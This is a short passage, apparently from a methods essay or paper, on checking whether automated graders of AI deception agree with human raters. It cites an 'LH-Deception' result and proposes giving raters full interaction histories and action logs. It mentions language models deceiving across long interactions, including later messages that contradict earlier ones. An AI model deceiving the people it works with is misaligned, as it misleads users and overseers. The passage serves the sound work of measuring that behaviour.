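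But a grader can apply a rubric exactly as intended and still miss most deception if the rubric covers only what a reader can see. In that case, agreement with human raters supports the grader's ranking of models by visible deception. To treat it as a ranking by all deception, a team also needs evidence that the share of deception that readers can't see is similar across models.

Better evidence can help raters catch more of the deception they would otherwise miss. *LH-Deception* reports that a grader with the full history of an interaction found more deception than one that saw a single turn. Some of the extra findings may be false alarms, but a rater who reads only the twentieth message can't notice that it contradicts the second. Raters should therefore get the full history, the action log and the model's answers to neutral questions. The team can have them label a sample first without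 this material and then with it. If the extra evidence raises one model's deception rate much more than another's, the human ranking based on the first labels was not a sound standard for the grader.
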